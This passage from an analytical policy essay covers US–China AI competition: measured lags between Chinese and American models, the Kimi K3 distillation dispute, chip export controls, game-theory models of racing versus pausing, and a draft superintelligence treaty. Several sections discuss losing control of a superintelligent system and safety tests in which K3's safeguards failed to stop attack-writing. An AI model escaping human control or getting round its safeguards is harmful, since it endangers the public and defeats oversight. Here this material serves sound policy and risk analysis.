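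Duties of conduct carry over to AI more easily, because they apply whether or not each contribution adds harm. The International Court of Justice said that a state must take more care the more likely and the more serious the possible harm is. A government that thought its AI programme might end in catastrophe would therefore have to be very careful. No treaty yet imposes such a duty for AI specifically, and the United States has resisted proposals for one. Dutch judges could order a 25% cut in emissions because governments had repeatedly endorsed cuts in that range at climate conferences, but there is no agreed measure of a state's fair share of AI risk.

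A government could also reply that it is taking care by building AI itself, because a rival would be more reckless. A duty to take reasonable measures does not rule that out, but it would require the government to assess the risk of its own programme, seek agreement with the rival, and support its claim that the rival would go ahead. A government in the lead would also have to examine how the follower is getting to the frontier, and whether it could get there without the leader's work.

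## How Chinese AI models have followed American ones, 2023 to 2026

American companies have built every frontier AI model since 2023, and Chinese companies have reached the same levels some months later. American officials who use the replaceability claim assume that China would get there just as soon if the United States held back. The length of the lag is fairly clear, but the claim depends on how long Chinese companies would have taken without American models to follow, which is much less clear.

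### How far behind China has been

The research group Epoch AI measures how far Chinese models lag behind American ones with an index that combines the results of many tests into one scale. For each day, it finds the last date on which the best American model was no better than the best Chinese model available that day, counting scores within one point as equal. The lag is the time since that date. From 2023 to the end of 2025 it averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, released by the American company OpenAI in March 2023.

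By this method the lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it drops. According to scores Epoch AI published in September 2026, the best Chinese model on 15 July, from Alibaba, had 153.6 points and was seven months behind. The next day Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3, which scored 157.3 and cut the lag to a little over four months. By 1 September no Chinese model had scored higher, and the lag was back to almost six months. If K3 had scored a quarter of a point more, it would have tied with an American model from March, and the lag on its release day would have been under three months. The margin of error on K3's score is about two and a half points either way, so the lag for any single model is approximate.

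Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run and modify them. The best American models are closed. In a separate comparison covering January to May 2026, Epoch AI found the best open-weight models four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones. This lenient test counted an open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of random re-estimates of the scores. When the open model had to have the higher score outright, the lag was six months. The frontier rises by about 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress, which is closer to the stricter figure.

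The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated a longer gap (CAISI, 2026). It tested V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and put it about eight months behind leading American models, while DeepSeek's own results suggested two months. The difference came from the choice of tests. Developers can train their models for public tests but not for ones they have never seen. V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of maths contest problems, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test of translating programs from one computer language to another, it scored 44% against 78%.

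CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the result, but it chose its tests before it saw any scores. Epoch AI's index also puts V4 Pro just below GPT-5, which was more than eight months old at the time. However, three other Chinese models released that month scored higher than V4 Pro, so part of that gap is DeepSeek's lag behind other Chinese developers.

Other summaries put China much closer. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, called the gap "effectively closed" in 2026. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3%. These percentages measure differences in scores, not time,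 so a 3% difference can mean a long lag on a test that nearly all the best models pass.

The choice of index matters just as much. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, put Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's. More than half of the first index consists of short programming jobs and tasks in which a model works as an agent, both of which Chinese developers have concentrated on.

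| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, partly on unpublished tests | 8 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
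| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

Each of these lags is the age of the American model that the best Chinese model has just matched. The replaceability claim is about how long China will take to match today's best American model, which will be longer if Chinese models are improving more slowly. That time is also harder to measure, because the leading companies hold back some of their best work. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026. Based on current trends, scaling01 estimates that a Chinese model will match it around March 2027, 11 months later.

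### Three ways to keep up

These lags arose while Chinese developers could study, test and use American models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with far less computing power, or compute, have stayed so close. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. A follower can invent better methods than the leader's, copy methods that the leader has shown to work, or train its models on the leader's outputs. Only invention can take it past the frontier, since the other two require a leader to follow.

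Chinese researchers do invent new methods. DeepSeek developed a way to reduce the memory a model needs for long texts, and a training method for reasoning that many other companies now use. A shortage of compute also pushes developers to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it. But testing ideas takes compute as well, and the leading companies use most of theirs for experiments. A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic also earns about twice as much as one at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices. Google and OpenAI developed the basic design of modern language models, the laws that predict how they improve with size, and the first reasoning models. Epoch AI therefore doubts that the followers can out-invent the leaders.

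Reasoning models are the best example of copying. OpenAI released o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released a model of the same kind, R1, just over four months later, on 20 January 2025. R1 scored four points above o1-preview on Epoch AI's index but three points below the full version of o1, released in December 2024. R1 seems to have used about a tenth as much training compute as o1, although the figure for o1 is a guess.

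OpenAI had not published its method, but by showing that the approach worked, it helped other developers decide where to spend their effort. American hydrogen bomb tests had done the same for Soviet designers. So a leader can speed up its followers even if it publishes nothing and loses no secrets to spies. It is hard to say how much time OpenAI's example saved DeepSeek. DeepSeek had described the training method it later used for R1 in a February 2024 paper, seven months before o1-preview, so it might have built a reasoning model without that example. But it would probably have taken longer to decide that the idea deserved a large training run.

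Copying also takes time and experimentation. A developer first has to find out which of several possible methods works, and a new training run then takes roughly three months, while the leader moves ahead. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would make little sense if they could simply copy. Ideas also flow the other way, since American companies can read Chinese papers and inspect Chinese open-weight models.

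The third route is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model. It needs little data. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) are enough to pass on much of R1's skill, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a maths test where R1 scored 97%, and 62% on a set of hard science questions where R1 scored 72%. The smallest scored 84% on the maths and 34% on the science. Distillation seems to pass on narrow skills well and broad knowledge badly.

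Distillation also cannot replace the long stage of trial and error in which a model learns to reason for itself, and a leader can refuse to let others use its best models. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for a good part of a tenfold shortage of compute, but not all of it. This route depends most on the leader, because a model trained only to imitate another is unlikely to become much better than it.

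### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 turned the shrinking gap between Chinese and American models into a political dispute. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open-weight model released up to then, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights within two weeks. In blind votes, developers preferred its web pages to those of every leading American model, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come so close for another six months, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* concluded that the American lead was gone.

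Anthropic had already accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of collecting millions of exchanges with Claude to train their own models. On 22 July, six days after the launch, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model", as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026). Fable 5 was then Anthropic's best public model. Kratsios added that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also accused the company of obtaining restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand, Quartz (2026) reported. CyberScoop noted that he gave no details of how the government knew.

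In the same post, Kratsios called distillation vital for making smaller, cheaper models and condemned only its covert use on an industrial scale (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). By September federal agencies had accused six Chinese companies. Analysts told Osmonbekov that distillation was not the only explanation for Chinese progress (*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, 2026).

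The release dates are the best argument against distillation as the main cause. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before K3. If training a model of K3's size takes about three months, Moonshot must have done most of it before Fable 5 was available. Moonshot's own engineering, compute and earlier work must therefore explain most of what K3 can do. K3 also beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, which is hard to do by imitation alone.

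But the timing does not rule out distillation. Distillation usually comes in the last stage of training, which is much shorter, and a few billion tokens may be enough. Moonshot could also have trained on the outputs of older American models for months before Fable came out. So Moonshot may have used Fable, as it is accused of doing, but Fable almost certainly does not explain K3.

K3's weakness at hacking is some indirect evidence of distillation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American testing institutes, reports that K3 fell well short of the best American models on hacking tasks. Given 41 known flaws in a web browser's code, K3 never took full control of the program, while the best models did so 20 times on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got through 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for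 the best American models. The Decoder thinks this pattern supports the accusation, which would make sense because the public versions of American models have safeguards against writing such attacks, leaving less to copy. But Moonshot may not have trained K3 for hacking, since none of the 35 tests it published covers hacking.

The accusation that China copies American models weakens the replaceability claim when the accusing government makes it. If American models account for much of Chinese progress, China would be further behind without them, and American development is helping to create the rival that justifies it. Officials can reply that copying explains only part of that progress and that Chinese engineers would get there anyway, but then they need to say how much later. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that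 the White House's April memorandum on distillation said copied models do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals.

Anthropic goes further than the White House, arguing in *2028* (2026) that Chinese developers have stayed close only because of their talent, gaps in export controls and distillation. If the United States and its allies closed the gaps and stopped the distillation, it says, they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells models that others want to copy. It wants the longer lead so that democracies can set the rules, and it thinks a close race would push companies on both sides to release models with less testing. It does not use the argument to say that American companies should slow down. But if Chinese progress depends so heavily on American chips and models, the United States has more power over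 the pace of both countries than the replaceability claim allows.

### Chips

China also depends on the United States and its allies for chips. Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to an analysis that Anthropic cites. American law restricts the sale of the best chips to China, but Chinese companies have found ways around it. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, which was possible because the controls covered chip sales but not remote use.

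A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). At the end of November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind their competitors. If the rule works, the lag should grow during 2027, which would be much better evidence of how far China depends on American chips than any estimate so far.

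Some Chinese developers expected a wider gap even before the rule. Epoch AI's analysis quotes Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, as saying early in 2026 that the gap "is actually widening", though K3 has since shown how quickly one release can narrow it. The controls could also speed up China's chip industry, but Anthropic sees little evidence of that so far. According to Epoch AI's analysis, the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but what happens after that is uncertain.

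The controls matter for the replaceability claim because a government can use them to slow a rival whether or not its own companies are building AI. If the United States paused its frontier programme, it could still keep its restrictions on chips, and China would have to advance with the compute it had.

### If the leader stopped

The newsletter writer mtslive argues in *America First* that many people hold conflicting beliefs. They believe that the United States cannot slow down because China would overtake it, but also that Chinese developers make progress by borrowing from American models. If the second belief is true, Chinese companies are racing to keep up and might also slow down if there were less to keep up with. An American slowdown could then slow AI development worldwide without a treaty.

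Suppose the frontier rises by 14 index points a year and the follower is 7 months, or about 8 points, behind. The leader's government then stops all of its developers from building anything more capable. (Stopping only one American company would barely affect the others, because the top few are usually within weeks or months of each other.) The follower then needs 7 / (1 − *f*) months to catch up, where *f* is the share of its pace that it loses when the leader stops. If it keeps its full pace, it catches up in 7 months. If it loses half its pace, it needs 14 months, and if it loses 80%, it needs 35.

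The delay to more dangerous systems can be longer than that. If the leader would have reached the level that worries people in 12 months, the follower has to cover those 12 months of progress as well as the 7 it is behind.

| Pace the follower loses | Time to match the frozen leader | Time to reach the dangerous level | Delay compared with no freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 19 months | 7 months |
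| Half | 14 months | 38 months | 26 months |
| 80% | 35 months | 95 months | 83 months |

Even in the first row, the leader's programme brings the dangerous level forward by 7 months. In the earlier example, where each year of preparation took one percentage point off the risk, losing those months would add about 0.6 points. The loss would add about 2.2 points in the second row and about 6.9 in the third. So the weaker form of the claim, that the leader adds no risk, fails in every row unless extra preparation time does nothing to reduce risk, and the amount of risk the leader adds depends on *f*.

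Nobody knows the value of *f*. Epoch AI has estimated how much compute distillation might save, but a saving in compute does not translate directly into months. The AI researcher Gavin Leech published a rough breakdown of where K3's abilities came from, but mtslive doubts that even Leech would be very confident in it, and calls the whole argument speculation. No Chinese model has led the index since 2023, so nobody has seen how fast Chinese developers move when there is no one ahead of them. mtslive suggests that researchers try to measure how much of each foreign release depends on public American models.

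The table may exaggerate the delay. The follower could still study and copy a frozen leader's existing models, so it might keep its full pace until it caught up and only then slow down. If it then lost half its pace, it would reach the dangerous level after 31 months instead of 38, and the delay would be 19 months. If it lost 80%, the delay would be 55 months instead of 83. The follower might also speed up, because American researchers and investors unable to continue at home could move their work abroad. A follower that became 25% faster would catch up in under six months. China's developers have also grown much stronger since 2023, so they may depend less on American models in the future than they did in the past.

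The delay could also be longer because companies increasingly use AI models to do AI research, and Anthropic says that Chinese developers use American models for this too. If American models stopped improving, Chinese developers would not get better ones to use for research or to learn from. A freeze on American models combined with controls on American chips would slow Chinese developers more than either would alone.

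The US government would object that a few months of delay would mean losing the lead. In the first row, China would catch up after 7 months and then set the frontier if its leaders wanted to go further. This fear underlies the stronger form of the claim, and the arithmetic does not remove it. But a freeze need not be permanent, because the leader would still have its chips and researchers and could start again as the follower drew level. York thought the United States could have caught up in the same way on the hydrogen bomb, but catching up is less certain with AI. A developer can keep a powerful model secret, and if AI speeds up its own development, the side that restarts late might not catch up.

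mtslive also raises the possibility that American companies could slow the release of new capabilities while their internal work went on, which would keep the American lead. This would deprive followers of models to copy, but the internal systems would go on improving. If the danger is loss of control inside the developer's own data centres, slower release would reduce it very little. It would do more against misuse by outsiders.

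### If the follower stopped

In the same example, a freeze by Chinese developers instead of American ones would not delay the dangerous level. American companies are not waiting for Chinese models, so they would still reach each new level on the same date. A Chinese official who said that the Americans would build it anyway would therefore be right about the frontier. An American official who said the same about China would be wrong, because an American freeze would delay the dangerous level by at least the length of the lag.

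Even so, a follower's programme can add risk. It could have an accident of its own, as in the earlier example where each programme carried a 6% risk. It can also make the leader less careful, because the follower's progress can become a reason for the leader not to regulate. After K3 came out, Axios wrote that tougher safety rules could slow American companies just as China accelerated. A follower that publishes its model's weights also gives the capability to people who could not have got it from the leader, or could have had it only under the leader's control.

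That last effect does not depend on being at the frontier. A company that runs a closed model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and cut off users. None of this is possible once the weights are public, because anyone can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. The UK AI Security Institute, quoted by The Decoder, calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". When the institutes tested K3, its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write attacks, and it completed the whole attack on the simulated company network in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had already done this, but K3 was a model that anyone with enough hardware could soon run.

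The institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. During that gap, software companies can use closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have a similar tool. Anthropic says the makers of Firefox used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Each new open-weight release shortens the time available for such repairs.

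A single Chinese developer can often fairly answer that another company would publish an equally strong model anyway. In August, a month after K3 came out, DeepSeek released a new version of V4 Pro that scored within about two points of K3. But Chinese companies lead among open-weight models, so China cannot point to a foreign rival that would publish an equal one. The Chinese government could restrict all of these releases, so it is in the same position as the American agency that excused one coal lease by pointing to others it controlled.

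## Proposals for a joint halt to superintelligence, and the models behind them

If only one side freezes its AI development, the other can keep going and catch up, so campaigners mostly ask both to stop. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, answered that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). The statement had not asked for a unilateral moratorium. His objection counts against a joint one only if China would build superintelligence whatever the United States did, which is the second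 premise of the replaceability claim.

### Two games

Researchers test that premise with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Many writers saw the Cold War arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which building is each state's best choice whatever its rival does. In an assurance game, which some writers call a trust dilemma, each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to build if the other builds.

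The same two states can be in either game, depending on how dangerous they think the technology is. Suppose winning is worth 1 to a state, losing 0, a joint halt 0.6 and a catastrophe −2. The probability of catastrophe is p if one state builds alone and 0.2 if both race, and each has an even chance of winning the race. A state that builds alone averages (1 − p) − 2p, or 1 − 3p. A state that holds back while its rival builds loses and still bears the risk, so it averages −2p. If both race, each averages 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 2, which is zero.

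| | Value to the state if p = 0.10 | Value to the state if p = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The state builds, its rival holds back | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Both build | 0 | 0 |
| The state holds back, its rival builds | −0.20 | −0.30 |

If the rival holds back, a state gets 0.6 by holding back too and 1 − 3p by building, so it prefers to hold back once p exceeds about 0.13. At p = 0.10 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and "the rival will build whatever we do" is a correct forecast. The state builds too, because it would rather race than lose, but its programme raises the chance of catastrophe from 10%, if the rival builds alone, to 20%.

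At p = 0.15 the game is an assurance game. Both the race and the joint halt are stable, meaning that neither state would gain by changing its choice alone. Which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. A government that wrongly believes its rival will build regardless can therefore cause a race by acting on that belief.

A halt can still be hard to reach in an assurance game. If t is the chance that the rival holds back, then at p = 0.15 holding back has an average payoff of 0.6t − 0.3(1 − t), and building has an average payoff of 0.55t. The state does better by holding back only if it is more than about 86% sure that its rival will too. The required confidence falls to 50% if a race carries a 30% risk instead of 20%. If a race carried a risk above 32%, the state would do better to hold back even against a rival certain to build.

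### From careless races to pauses

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) began this line of work with *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it finishes first without a disaster, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams.

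When nobody knows how skilled anyone is, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1 (full safety). With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If the two teams are only half as hostile, they take every precaution and the risk falls to zero. The risk is higher when teams know each other's skill. For two fully hostile teams, it rises from 50% to 67%, because teams that know they are level cut more corners. This is a concern for treaties that would let rivals see each other's progress, although inspectors of a halt would be checking whether anyone was racing at all.

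In this model, nobody can decline to race and a disaster is never worse than the success of a hated rival, so the model can measure how dangerous a race gets but not whether anyone would stop. Roussel and colleagues changed both assumptions. In their model, each of two states either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pauses, which means working more slowly with maximum safety. They chose 15% after looking at surveys of AI researchers, though the typical estimate for extinction is nearer 5%.

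The cost of losing control, C, can be greater than the value of a safe win, which is 1. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (the winner takes everything), and σ is uncertainty about the technology, which makes the better-placed state less sure of winning. If the rival pauses, a state does better to pause too when C is at least

(W / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−B)) × L − 1,

where L is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and B = 0.15/σ is the boost from racing. If the rival races, the state should still pause when C is at least

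(0.85W / 0.15) × (exp(B) − 1) × L − 1.

These thresholds divide the possibilities into four "worlds". The table gives the values of C in each world when W = 1 and σ = 0.1. In the last column, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

| World | Stable outcome | C, evenly matched states | C, one state well ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
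| Trust | Both race, or both pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, follower races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Between evenly matched states, a mutual pause can last once losing control is 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. That figure falls to about 0.8 if W drops to 0.7, or if σ doubles to 0.2. When one state is well ahead, it is easier to persuade than its rival, because it will probably win even if it is careful, while the follower has more to gain from cutting corners. This gives some support to an American official's fear that China would exploit an American pause, but in the Subversion world the United States would still do better to pause.

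In this model, though, one of the two states always builds superintelligence in the end, even if both "pause". The leader in the last column would still win 62% of the time if it paused while the follower raced, and a treaty that stopped the work altogether would remove that chance. The results therefore support a slow and careful programme more than the moratorium that Roussel and colleagues want to defend.

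They also argue that governments increasingly fear loss of control, which would raise C. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter for a six-month pause with over 30,000 signatures, a declaration by 28 countries at the Bletchley Park summit in England, and the new government AI safety institutes. But declarations are easy to sign, and none of this shows what value any government would put on C when it had to choose.

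### Does a decisive prize bring its own danger?

A bigger prize makes a halt harder. If winning were worth 2 instead of 1 in the first example, building alone would be worth 2 − 4p, and the threshold for a stable halt would rise from 13% to 35%. Supporters of an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence think the prize is enormous, because the first state to have superintelligence could overpower all others, even those with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this assumption for the sake of argument and conclude that it is a reason not to race.

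The first danger is war, because a state that fears losing the race may attack its rival's data centres before the work is finished. It would hold off in only three cases. It might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then the two states are not racing. The rival might be able to hide its progress, but that is unlikely for such a huge project. Or the state might think it could win the race itself, but then the race is so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety. Spying does not solve the problem, because a state that can steal its rival's work will keep up, and one that cannot may attack.

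The second danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat every army would also threaten the state that built it. A state could gain a decisive lead only if AI improved very suddenly, because slower progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. Sudden improvement would leave little time to develop methods of control. The third danger is that the few people in command of a superintelligence would have as much power over their own country as over foreign ones, so the United States might lose its democracy even if it won the race.

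If Katzke and Futerman are right, p rises with the size of the prize, and the people who most want to race are in an assurance game. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 1 for a race, 2 for building alone and 0 for holding back alone. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will, compared with 86% in the earlier example. This is why they think a treaty could work with far from perfect checks. But these payoffs are not estimates, and a government that thought a race only slightly worse than a halt would demand much better checks.

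They also give an example in which building looks rational. The United States is close to superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it if it builds. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. A government that considers these two outcomes equally bad will build. An agreement could lower the chance that China goes ahead, but would have to bring that chance below 10% to make stopping the better choice.

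Fear of domination could still prevent a halt. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that officials might reason as some did in the Cold War, when "Better dead than Red" meant that losing was worse than risking nuclear war. If the first example is changed so that losing is as bad as catastrophe, worth −2 instead of 0, the joint halt is still stable at p = 0.15, but each state must be 96% sure that the other will hold back before it does.

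### What the rival wants

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. Its government does not talk publicly as if it were, and they see nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of such a race was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. Even the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were racing, since it has loosened some of its controls on selling advanced chips to China. Like Mateusz, they worry that the United States could push China into a race, but they think merely talking as if one were under way could do it.

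Public statements are weak evidence of what a state is doing, as the Soviet germ weapons programme showed. Chinese companies have also openly declared their ambition to build superintelligence. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, announced a roadmap to it, with more than $53 billion of investment, around the time of the October 2025 statement. A company's ambition isn't a government's, but it means a Chinese state that decided to race would not start from nothing.

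The two governments may also disagree about p. Suppose American leaders put it at 0.15 and Chinese leaders at 0.05. China would then build whatever the United States did, and American leaders, who would have preferred a joint halt, would build as well. One optimistic government is enough to start a race, and so is a mistaken belief on each side that the other is optimistic. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely but also leads them to underestimate the danger of losing control.

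They recommend sharing research on AI safety, because no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing could make a halt more or less likely. Evidence that the technology is dangerous would raise the less worried government's estimate of p. Methods that made it safer would lower p, and a fall from 0.15 to 0.10 would turn the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma, although the race that followed should also be less deadly.

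### A promise not to exploit victory

A state that expects to win could also make losing less frightening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a United States that gets powerful AI well before anyone else and promises not to use it to threaten the survival of other countries. The promise is meant to discourage rivals from attacking first, and the paper does not assume that anyone stops building. But such a promise could make a halt more stable. Suppose it cut the value of winning from 1 to 0.85 and raised the value of losing from 0 to 0.3. At p = 0.10, building alone would then be worth 0.565, less than the 0.6 from a joint halt, so the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

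A state that promises to halt has difficulty convincing its rivals that it will keep its word. A public promise puts the state's reputation at stake, but a state powerful enough to dominate the world might no longer care about that. Its leaders or their intentions might also change. Making a large sacrifice in advance would not prove the state's sincerity, because an aggressive government would make the same sacrifice if that kept its rivals from responding until it was ready. A deposit that the state would forfeit if it broke its word is more promising, but the deposit would have to be worth more to the state than world domination.

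The United States could instead build AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries' sovereignty. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and foreign governments could not easily check that the United States had no systems without this restriction. Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint is very hard if everyone is sure that the United States will dominate. It is easier in the more realistic case, where rivals doubt that the United States could dominate or would want to, because a little reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack.

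### A draft agreement

Several groups have drafted treaties that would make one state's restraint depend on that of others. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early one. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, published a much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues accept part of the claim that a rival would build the technology anyway. They think a Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that a halt by both countries might last a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that would eventually cover the world.

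The draft bans using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations to train a new model, and requires approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24, so training a new model of that size would be illegal, though people could keep using existing ones. Owners of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

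Inspectors would start with the largest groups of chips, reaching those above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day, those above 100 by the hundredth day, and the rest within two years. This order makes sense because 10,000 H100s could reach the banned level in about 28 hours, while 16 would need two years.

The draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable. Each year, developers need about a third as many operations as the year before to reach the same ability, so a limit on operations alone would soon be too loose. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 such researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them.

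The two governments would begin with joint declarations and exchanges of information, then test ways of checking each other's chips, and only then accept the limits, so neither would have to stop on trust. Each could also use its own spies and satellites. This conditional commitment answers the replaceability claim better than unilateral restraint does, because the rival has to show what it would do. If China refused to declare its chips or admit inspectors, American officials would have evidence that it would build superintelligence anyway, which they now mostly assume. If China agreed, that forecast would be wrong, or at least much weaker.

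Inspections can make a halt stable even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example with p = 0.10, building alone is worth 0.7 to a state and keeping to the halt is worth 0.6. Suppose a state caught cheating faces a new race on equal terms, which is worth 0 to it. If the chance of being caught is d, cheating is worth 0.7 × (1 − d) on average, which is less than 0.6 once d is above 14%. If the cheat's head start would let it win the new race three times out of four, d has to be above 20%. In either case, inspections can miss most cheating and still deter it, but only if they catch the rest early enough for the other side to respond.

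In the draft, however, one state's cheating does not free the others to build superintelligence, because Scher and colleagues reason that nobody must ever be allowed to build it. A state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips, and it remains exposed to "Protective Actions" ranging from cyberattacks to air strikes. This replaces the threat to build with a threat to attack, and the two leading members both have nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman think force would rarely be necessary, because no rational state would want to restart so dangerous a race. A government that fears its rival above all is unlikely to accept that assurance and sign away its right to catch up.

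The draft's inspection rules also have a gap. Members could demand a visit to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the executive council agreed unanimously. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so either could block an inspection of its own territory, and the other would have to rely on its spies. Spies could probably find a large data centre, which uses as much electricity as a small city, but Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers developing a new method on ordinary computers would be much harder to detect. They also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

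The proposal also becomes harder to enforce as AI improves. Scher and colleagues designed it for a world in which nobody had yet trained a dangerous system. Once an AI can do much of AI research, inspectors would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Less than a year later, in October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that AI coding agents already had a crucial role in AI engineering. They expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, whatever governments agree. In that case a treaty would delay superintelligence for an uncertain length of time, and Scher and colleagues think that learning to control such systems could take decades.

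## The American refusal to slow down, 2024 to 2026

No government has taken up the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. The United States matters most to any such treaty because its companies build the most advanced AI. Since 2025, U.S. officials have turned down international commitments on AI and dismissed calls from American AI companies to slow down, usually citing competition with China.

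### From a commission's proposal to national policy

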